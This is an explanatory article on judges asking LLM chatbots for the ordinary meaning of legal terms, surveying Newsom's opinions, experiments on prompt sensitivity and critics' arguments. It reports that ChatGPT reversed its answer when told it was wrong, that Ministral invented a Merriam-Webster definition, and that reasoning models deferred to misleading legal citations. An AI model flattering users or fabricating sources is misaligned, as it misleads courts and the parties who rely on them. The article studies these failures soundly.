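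A 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy provides the best evidence that a model's answers can differ from what it has learned. They compared two ways of finding out what a model has learned about grammar. One is to look at its probabilities. Models generally give the grammatical "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The other is to ask the model whether a sentence is good English, and the answers were sometimes inconsistent with the probabilities. Waldon and his colleagues suggest that the same could happen with the meaning of words. A model might give a very low probability to "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment", a sign that "landscaping" fits poorly, and still say yes when a judge asks whether installing a trampoline counts as landscaping.

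That example is hypothetical, and Hu and Levy's grammar example concerns models from 2023 or earlier. Waldon and his co-authors also wrote that LLMs probably lack the abstract reasoning to work out original observations about language, an assumption that is much less safe now. But their objection also applies to a chatbot that reasons well, because it can still answer without having analysed how its training data uses "landscaping". They also saw no reliable way yet to check a chatbot's answer against what it had learned.

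### Prejudiced prompting

Newsom tended to think that chatbots were harder to manipulate than dictionaries and canons if the judge discloses the whole process. Full disclosure is difficult with a commercial chatbot. The company can change the model or its system prompt without notice, and ChatGPT by default draws on a user's earlier chats. Users may also be unable to see or set the temperature and the random seed used in sampling. Newsom reported his questions with unusual care, but another court still could not repeat them under the same conditions.

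The legal scholar Thomas Lee and the linguist Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times. It answered yes 68 times and never gave a flat no. In 18 answers it said that the work could be landscaping but not in the traditional sense, and in the other 14 that it could be under certain conditions. In a separate test they told ChatGPT that its answer was wrong, and it changed its answer. Waldon and colleagues accept that a judge could easily avoid these problems, since no judge would publish such an exchange. They wanted to see whether someone could still steer the answer with a question that looked neutral.

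They used Ministral-8B, a small open model from the French company Mistral AI, with a low temperature and a fixed starting number so that others could reproduce the results. When they entered Newsom's original question, the answer was that installing an in-ground trampoline "can be considered a form of landscaping". They then added, "If not, what would you call it?" The new answer was that the work was "not typically considered 'landscaping' in the traditional sense", and it included other names such as "recreational structure installation".

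They also changed Newsom's question about "physically restrained" to ask what kinds of meanings people associate with the phrase. Ministral listed six, the last being a feeling of emotional or psychological restraint. Waldon and his co-authors see a contradiction with its earlier answer, which emphasised physical force. This example is weaker than the trampoline one, because the new question assumes that there are several meanings and the answer still began by defining the phrase as restraint "by physical means".

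Waldon and his co-authors call the danger prejudiced prompting, which means wording a question, knowingly or not, so that it favours one answer. Newsom's thirty queries offer little protection against it because he asked the same question every time. He tested how much the answers vary by chance and between chatbots, but not how much they depend on the wording.

Waldon and colleagues present the demonstration as a proof of concept. They tested one small model on two phrases, took a single answer to each question, and acknowledged that larger models might be harder to steer. They also searched by hand for wordings that would change the answer, as a judge with a preferred outcome might, so the demonstration doesn't show how often an honest change of wording would matter. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), which Waldon and Schneider co-wrote, later tested the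 effect of question format on a larger scale.

Newsom had anticipated part of this objection. Lawyers and judges can also pick the dictionary that suits them, he wrote, and nobody abandons dictionaries for that reason. Waldon and his co-authors agree about dictionaries, so their demonstration counts against a supposed advantage of chatbots without showing that chatbots are worse. They argue that the risk may be greater with chatbots, citing research on automation that found people tend to stop looking for contrary information once they accept a computer's answer. Judges also have decades of practice in distrusting selective quotation from dictionaries, but very little with prompts.

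### Why a perfect answer could still mislead

The objection from context would apply to a flawless chatbot. The authors illustrate it with four versions of Hart's rule about vehicles in the park:

- No vehicles may enter the park.
- No cars, trucks, and other vehicles may enter the park.
- No cars, bicycles, skateboards, wheelchairs, and other vehicles may enter the park.
- No vehicles may enter Retiro Park. (This park in Madrid has a large lake.)

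The list that begins with cars and trucks suggests that "vehicles" covers motorcycles but not roller skates, while the list with skateboards suggests that it covers roller skates too. In Retiro Park, the word plausibly covers canoes. A chatbot might correctly report that most people consider cars and trucks vehicles, but not roller skates or canoes. A judge who applied that answer to all four rules would still get some of them wrong.

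The same goes for asking people. Newsom would ideally ask every living speaker of American English what "physically restrained" ordinarily means, if that were practical. Waldon and colleagues reply that such a survey would measure what the phrase means in the abstract, which may differ from what it means in the sentencing guidelines. People also cannot always explain how they use their own language.

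This is the most durable of the authors' objections, and it applies most strongly to the general question that Newsom came to prefer. *Snell*, for example, depended on an answer about playground equipment in the insurance application, which neither of Newsom's questions to ChatGPT mentioned. A judge could give a chatbot the whole document and ask what a word means there. That would supply the missing context, but the judge would still have to worry about the wording of the question and whether the answer reflects how people really read.

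### Asking for arguments

For anyone who does use an LLM in interpretation, the authors offer a checklist:

- Use open models, so that the other side and higher courts can put questions to the same model.
- Record the model, its version, its settings and the entire exchange.
- Try several models and several prompts.
- Check every factual claim independently.
- Consult experts in linguistics and AI.

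Their main proposal, though, is that judges instead ask a chatbot for arguments on each side and then weigh them, which they call dialectical use. They compare this to discussing a case with a law clerk, who may suggest a reading that the judge had missed. The judge must still give reasons for the decision other than the clerk's opinion.

They tried this on *Deleon*, again with Ministral, asking for the strongest argument that "physically restrained," as ordinary English speakers use the phrase, requires tangible force through bodily contact or some device. Some of the answer was good. It included the points that "police physically restrained the crowd" would make no sense if the police had merely talked the crowd into leaving, and that English speakers contrast physical restraint with verbal restraint.

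But the answer also included a definition of "restrain" that Ministral had invented and attributed to the Merriam-Webster dictionary. Waldon and his co-authors searched the internet for the quoted words and didn't find them. Newsom had suggested that inventions would matter less when a judge asks about ordinary meaning in general, but a false dictionary entry could sway a textualist.

In a new chat, they asked for the strongest argument against the same claim. Ministral gave the examples of a child told to stay in a bedroom as a punishment and a person who feels unable to leave a crowded room because of social norms. The authors doubted that most people would call either of them physically restrained. But both limit their own movements without anyone touching them, which is close to the broader reading of the phrase. The authors credit the exercise with leading them to the ambiguity they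 went on to analyse. That may be too much credit, since Ministral's answers never described the phrase as ambiguous. Trained linguists saw the pattern in its examples, which a judge might miss.

Brainstorming gives a judge some protection from the bias the article describes. When the judge asks for arguments on both sides, one slanted question is less likely to settle the matter, and differences between answers are useful because they raise more ideas. The judge can also check an argument about crowds and police against other examples, but can't check a bare verdict that way. Waldon and his co-authors therefore accept even closed commercial chatbots for brainstorming, as long as the judge verifies any factual claims.

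The protection is only partial, because the judge still chooses how to state the claim, when to stop asking and which arguments to believe. The abstract of Coan and Surden's *Artificial Intelligence and Constitutional Interpretation* (2024) describes LLM outputs as highly sensitive to prompts and counterarguments, which is a problem for brainstorming as well as for direct queries. A chatbot may also argue one side badly, as Ministral arguably did with the child in the bedroom, and a judge could wrongly conclude that the side's case is weak. Waldon and colleagues did not test the method on judges, who might adopt whichever argument supports the view they already hold.

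## Do experiments support the warning, and what do its critics say?

In October 2025, a month before the *Georgetown Law Journal* published the warning to judges, Purushothama and colleagues, including Waldon and Schneider, released a much larger test of how stable LLMs' answers are. They first called it *Not ready for the bench* and presented a revised version at a computing conference in Montreal in June 2026. They reused the 138 scenarios from the 2023 insurance study to compare the models' answers with those people had already given.

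They tested GPT-4 and fourteen open-weight models, which anyone can download. The open-weight models ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to versions of Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). Most came in two forms, with and without instruction tuning.

### One claim in nine wordings

In one scenario, Belinda's home insurance covers "Escape of Water". The policy defines this as damage from water that flows suddenly and unexpectedly from an "internal source", and gives a burst pipe as an example. Belinda fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and damages her walls. The researchers asked the models to consider how ordinary speakers of English would understand "internal source", and then asked about coverage in nine ways. The right-hand column shows how someone who thinks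 the policy does not cover Belinda should answer each version.

| Question | Answer meaning "not covered" |
|---|---|
| Is Belinda covered, yes or no? | No |
| Is Belinda covered, no or yes? | No |
| Is Belinda not covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Do you agree that Belinda is covered? | No |
| Do you agree that Belinda is not covered? | Yes |
| Do you disagree that Belinda is covered? | Yes |
| Do you disagree that Belinda is not covered? | No |
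| Options: A. covered, B. not covered | B |
| Options: A. not covered, B. covered | A |

If a model output "yes" for all seven yes-or-no questions, four of its answers would mean that Belinda is covered and three would mean that she is not. The design therefore exposes models that tend to output a particular word or option whatever the question.

The researchers took each answer from the probabilities that the model gave to the first word of its reply. They added up the probabilities of the words that meant "covered", did the same for "not covered", and subtracted:

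Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

A positive Δ counts as a verdict for the policyholder. If a model's probabilities matched people's answers perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5Δ + 0.5. GPT-4's Δ was 0.85 on the first wording of Belinda's question, so with a perfect match 92.5% of people would have answered "covered", but only 17% thought the policy covered her.

### How often the verdict changed

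Six of the fifteen models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question. *Not ready for the bench* compares them to a stopped clock, which is right twice a day. Models reached the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. The largest untuned version of Llama 3 found coverage 64 percentage points more often on one of the "agree" questions than on the other.

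The figure of nine in 2,070 makes GPT-4 look more erratic than it was. In 125 of its 138 scenarios, at least seven of the nine wordings produced the same verdict. Four wordings accounted for about two-thirds of the minority answers across all the models: both "disagree" questions, the "agree" question with "not", and the multiple-choice question that lists "covered" first. A judge is unlikely to use some of these, such as asking a chatbot whether it disagrees that Belinda is not covered. But the multiple-choice question is ordinary, so awkward grammar cannot be the whole explanation. On the other five wordings, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time in 92 scenarios and contradicted itself in the remaining third.

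### How well the models matched people

The researchers used R², the share of the variation in human answers that a model's probabilities account for, to measure how closely each model agreed with people. With the wording that worked best for each model, GPT-4 scored 0.60 and the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.52. No other model scored above 0.27, the score of Ministral, which Waldon and his co-authors had steered by hand in the law review article, and several scored close to zero. On one wording, the larger tuned Llama's answers tended to be the opposite of people's. The researchers suspect that models sometimes answer a different question from the one asked when it contains a negation.

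GPT-4's verdicts with the best wording matched the majority of people in 83% of scenarios. Always answering "covered" would have matched the majority in 61%. The 83% overstates the accuracy a judge could expect, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between the two verdicts, which a judge could not do. The researchers argue that an error rate of one in six defeats the purpose of such a tool.

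In four of the six pairs of tuned and untuned models, the tuned version matched people better on its best wording. For the largest Llama, R² rose from 0.25 to 0.52 with tuning. This does not fit well with the law review article's argument that instruction data takes chatbots further from everyday English. The comparison favours the tuned models, because untuned ones are not built to answer questions, but it gives no sign that tuning does harm overall.

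### Is the test fair?

Purushothama and colleagues would rule out any model whose answers are unstable or disagree with those of lay readers. It is reasonable to expect agreement from a tool for finding ordinary meaning, which depends on what ordinary readers understand. At a Supreme Court hearing, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers would probably be the most useful way to settle such questions. But perfect agreement is unattainable. Each scenario had only about 30 human answers, so where people split evenly, the measured share will typically be off by about nine percentage points by chance. The 2023 researchers also wrote a third of the scenarios to be controversial, and matching a narrow majority in those is weak evidence that a model reads as lay people do.

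Stability is harder to judge, because people's answers also shift with the wording of a question. The researchers collected no new human answers, so nobody knows how often people's answers would shift across the same nine questions. Comparing models with people would be fairer than requiring models to be perfectly consistent. Instability would still matter in court even if people were just as changeable, because a lawyer can try nine wordings on a chatbot in a few minutes and show the judge only the one that gives the most favorable answer. This is much harder to do with a survey.

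The comparison with people is also somewhat inexact. Participants in 2023 were asked whether the policy covered the claim and could answer "Can't Decide", while the models had to choose and were asked about a particular term. A bathtub is plainly an internal source of something, so the more obvious doubt about Belinda's claim is whether paint counts as water. A question about "internal source" may have steered GPT-4 away from that issue.

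Forcing a yes or no answer also differs from what judges do. Each prompt ended with a cue such as "Final answer is:", which the researchers acknowledge a judge would probably not use. When Lee and Egbert asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times, 32 of the answers included qualifications, which a forced yes or no removes. Newsom also came to prefer asking what a term means in general, which this experiment did not test. Reading only the first word of each reply seems sound, at least for the largest untuned Llama. The researchers read all 1,242 of its replies and found that the first word gave the wrong verdict in ten of them.

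They acknowledge other limitations. The scenarios are few, cover only insurance, and may not represent the disputes that reach courts. Every model except GPT-2 may have been trained on the 2023 data, which would make the models look better than they are. But none of them was a reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), so the results may underestimate what LLMs can do.

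The revised version has a narrower conclusion, that training on vast amounts of text is not enough to make a model good at ordinary meaning. This training was Newsom's main reason for trusting chatbots. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion better than it supports a general claim about LLMs, but both versions still end with the claim that the evidence "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof".

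### The dispute over contracts

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman argued that LLMs could help courts read contracts more cheaply and consistently, and that the models only had to be good enough and harder to misuse than the alternatives. They checked whether the models' answers were stable by using 20 machine-written paraphrases of each of five contract scenarios. Jonathan Choi then had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each scenario, and found that the answers depended heavily on the phrasing, the model and the method of extracting a verdict. Choi's test covers many more wordings than the insurance experiment but far fewer disputes. The revised version of *Not ready for the bench* notes that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable responses to a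 changed question.

Lee and Egbert objected on different grounds, arguing that conclusions drawn from LLMs are harder to replicate, less transparent and less general than those drawn from searches of text corpora.

James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein went further in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026). Besides the problem of reliability, they describe an "epistemic gap": whether these methods measure what their supporters think they measure. They reject four reasons for believing so, including the size of the training data and the persuasiveness of the answers. They also argue that no experiment can show that a model's interpretations are correct, because "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". If they are right, the insurance experiment can show that GPT-4 disagrees with most lay readers about Belinda's paint, but not that the lay readers have the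 law right.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply to these critics, including Waldon's group, with a test that has known correct answers. They took real, signed contracts and hid a term that the parties had negotiated, usually one about what happens if a certain event occurs. They then described such an event and asked readers to predict the hidden term. Lay people were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Law students did slightly better, experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and LLMs were right 88% of the time. Models with different training consistently gave the same answer, even when prompted in various ways.

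Arbel and Hoffman tested whether the models were just relying on what contracts usually contain. They rewrote contracts to reverse their direction, and the predictions changed with the text. They estimate that about a third of the models' success came from the specific language of the contract and two-thirds from general expectations about how deals work. When the parties had chosen unusual terms, the models were right only about 60% of the time, although they still beat every human group.

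This is the best evidence in the models' favour, and it shows that researchers can check at least some of the models' interpretive predictions. But it tests a different skill from the one Newsom wanted to use. Commercial lawyers drafted the hidden terms, often from templates, and a model can predict what such lawyers write very well without knowing how the public understands "landscaping". To rely on a model for terms that the parties never wrote, a court would also have to assume that success with hidden terms carries over. Arbel and Hoffman think this is usually safe unless the parties deliberately left the point unsettled. They suggest that courts treat predictions as ordinary evidence, open to challenge, and that parties name a model in the contract. Naming a model would stop each side from picking a favourable one after a dispute begins, but either side could still pick a favourable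 prompt.

### Compared with what?

Martínez's results challenge Waldon and his colleagues more directly, because they concern ordinary meaning and draw on past American cases. According to *Not ready for the bench*, Martínez compared LLMs with judges, lawyers and lay people, and GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority on 78% of the questions and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concluded that, under controlled conditions, LLMs can track lay consensus at "at least as high a rate as the court".

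This is close to the 83% in the insurance experiment, so the two sides mostly agree about GPT-4's performance and disagree about what follows from it. Purushothama and colleagues hold that judges should hesitate to trust a system that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when. Martínez's comparison with courts seems more useful. If judges using dictionaries and canons miss the lay reading about as often, GPT-4's error rate is not by itself a reason to prefer those tools. But a judge who consults a chatbot still has the dictionary and the canons, so what matters in practice is whether the chatbot corrects the judge's mistakes or repeats them, which neither overall score measures. Martínez also asked plain yes-or-no questions, so GPT-4's agreement with lay readers does not show that its answers would stay the same if the questions were reworded.

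Other scholars are also hopeful. According to Purushothama and colleagues, they include Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, who published *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms* in 2024.

### A dog in a hot car

Like Newsom, Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals consulted a chatbot in an opinion. In *Ross v. United States*, an animal-cruelty case, he asked it whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this as a way of testing claims about "common knowledge".

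The question was about dogs and heat, so most of the linguists' objections do not apply to it, but a related one does. A chatbot may have more information about how heat affects dogs than most people do, so its answer can be correct without being evidence that the fact is common knowledge. Deahl's use resembles Newsom's in that both judges wanted to learn something about people in general from a chatbot's answers.

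### Do newer models do better?

The best current models are far ahead of all fifteen in the insurance experiment. Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider ran a follow-up with GPT-5, which LegIT lists among its 2026 publications as *Sense and sensitivity*. They based their scenarios on the insurance ones, collected new human answers and used fewer wordings. According to the summary in *Not ready for the bench*, GPT-5 was relatively stable when it reasoned before answering, but it still did not match people's answers well. A model can therefore give stable answers that differ from those of lay readers, so passing a stability test is no evidence that it agrees with them.

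Evidence from outside law also suggests that reasoning makes a model's answers more stable. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic problems about what is in front of or behind what. Allowing a little reasoning instead of none raised the model's consistency between equivalent versions of a problem by 16.8 percentage points. With more reasoning, it was nearly perfect on all but the longest problems. Even with high reasoning effort, it solved 94% of the longest problems in their original form but only 65% in the equivalent form.

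Two studies of legal tasks are less encouraging. *When Reasoning Becomes Overthinking* found that more reasoning made models worse at classifying legal text, because they treated ambiguous terms too critically. GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Finding extra difficulties in a term could also make a model's interpretation differ more from that of ordinary readers, though the study did not test this.

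*Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) examined how models respond to prompts containing misleading legal citations. On a measure of how well models retain their knowledge when given such prompts, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 120B scored 43.1%, while the smaller Llama 3.1 scored 78.2%. The suggested explanation is that reasoning models are more inclined to rationalise the material they are given. This matters for judges who want to give a chatbot context, because the papers in a case include each side's arguments and citations. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the scores are little guide to how the best models perform now.

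Models also vary less than people do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared the two on 25 questions about whether something was reasonable, a standard that many legal rules use. The models followed people's judgements fairly well overall, but their answers clustered tightly while people's were widely spread. On a question about detaining an immigrant, a model's rating was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models shared lay people's intuitions even where those intuitions differ from legal doctrine, but often exaggerated or understated the size of an effect.

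The lack of variation in chatbot answers is a practical problem for rules like *contra proferentem*, which apply only when a text is unclear. If a third of readers think a policy covers a claim and a chatbot answers "not covered" ten times out of ten, its answer matches the majority view. But a judge could easily conclude from the unanimity that the term is clear, a mistake that lay people and judges already tend to make.

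### What better models could change

Better models could remove the objections that rest on incompetence, such as verdicts that reverse when the answer options are swapped, or the dictionary entry that Ministral invented. Results with GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 suggest that much of the instability is already disappearing. Better models could also fix poor linguistic analysis, so it would be unwise to base a lasting case against chatbots on it.

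Models' agreement with lay readers could also improve, but greater ability will not guarantee it. A very capable model might work out the best legal reading of Belinda's policy and still misjudge how many people would share it. Researchers can measure agreement only by comparing models with new surveys, and a model that matches lay readers on insurance policies might not match them on criminal statutes.

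It is less clear whether better models could describe the patterns of usage they have learned. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald state their finding in the title of a 2025 paper, *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. In *Ordinary Meaning in Legal Interpretation* (2026), the linguist Stefan Gries, who has worked with members of LegIT, proposes using embeddings instead of questioning an LLM. Embeddings represent words as lists of numbers based on how people use them in a corpus, so a researcher can calculate how close two words are. Gries argues that this is easier to replicate. It would avoid both self-reports and prompts, but someone would still have to choose the corpus and set a threshold for closeness.

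Some objections apply no matter how capable the model is. Even a perfect account of a word's general meaning doesn't settle what the word means in a particular text. A higher court can't query a model that the company has withdrawn. Two fair questions can have different correct answers, and a lawyer can choose which one to ask.
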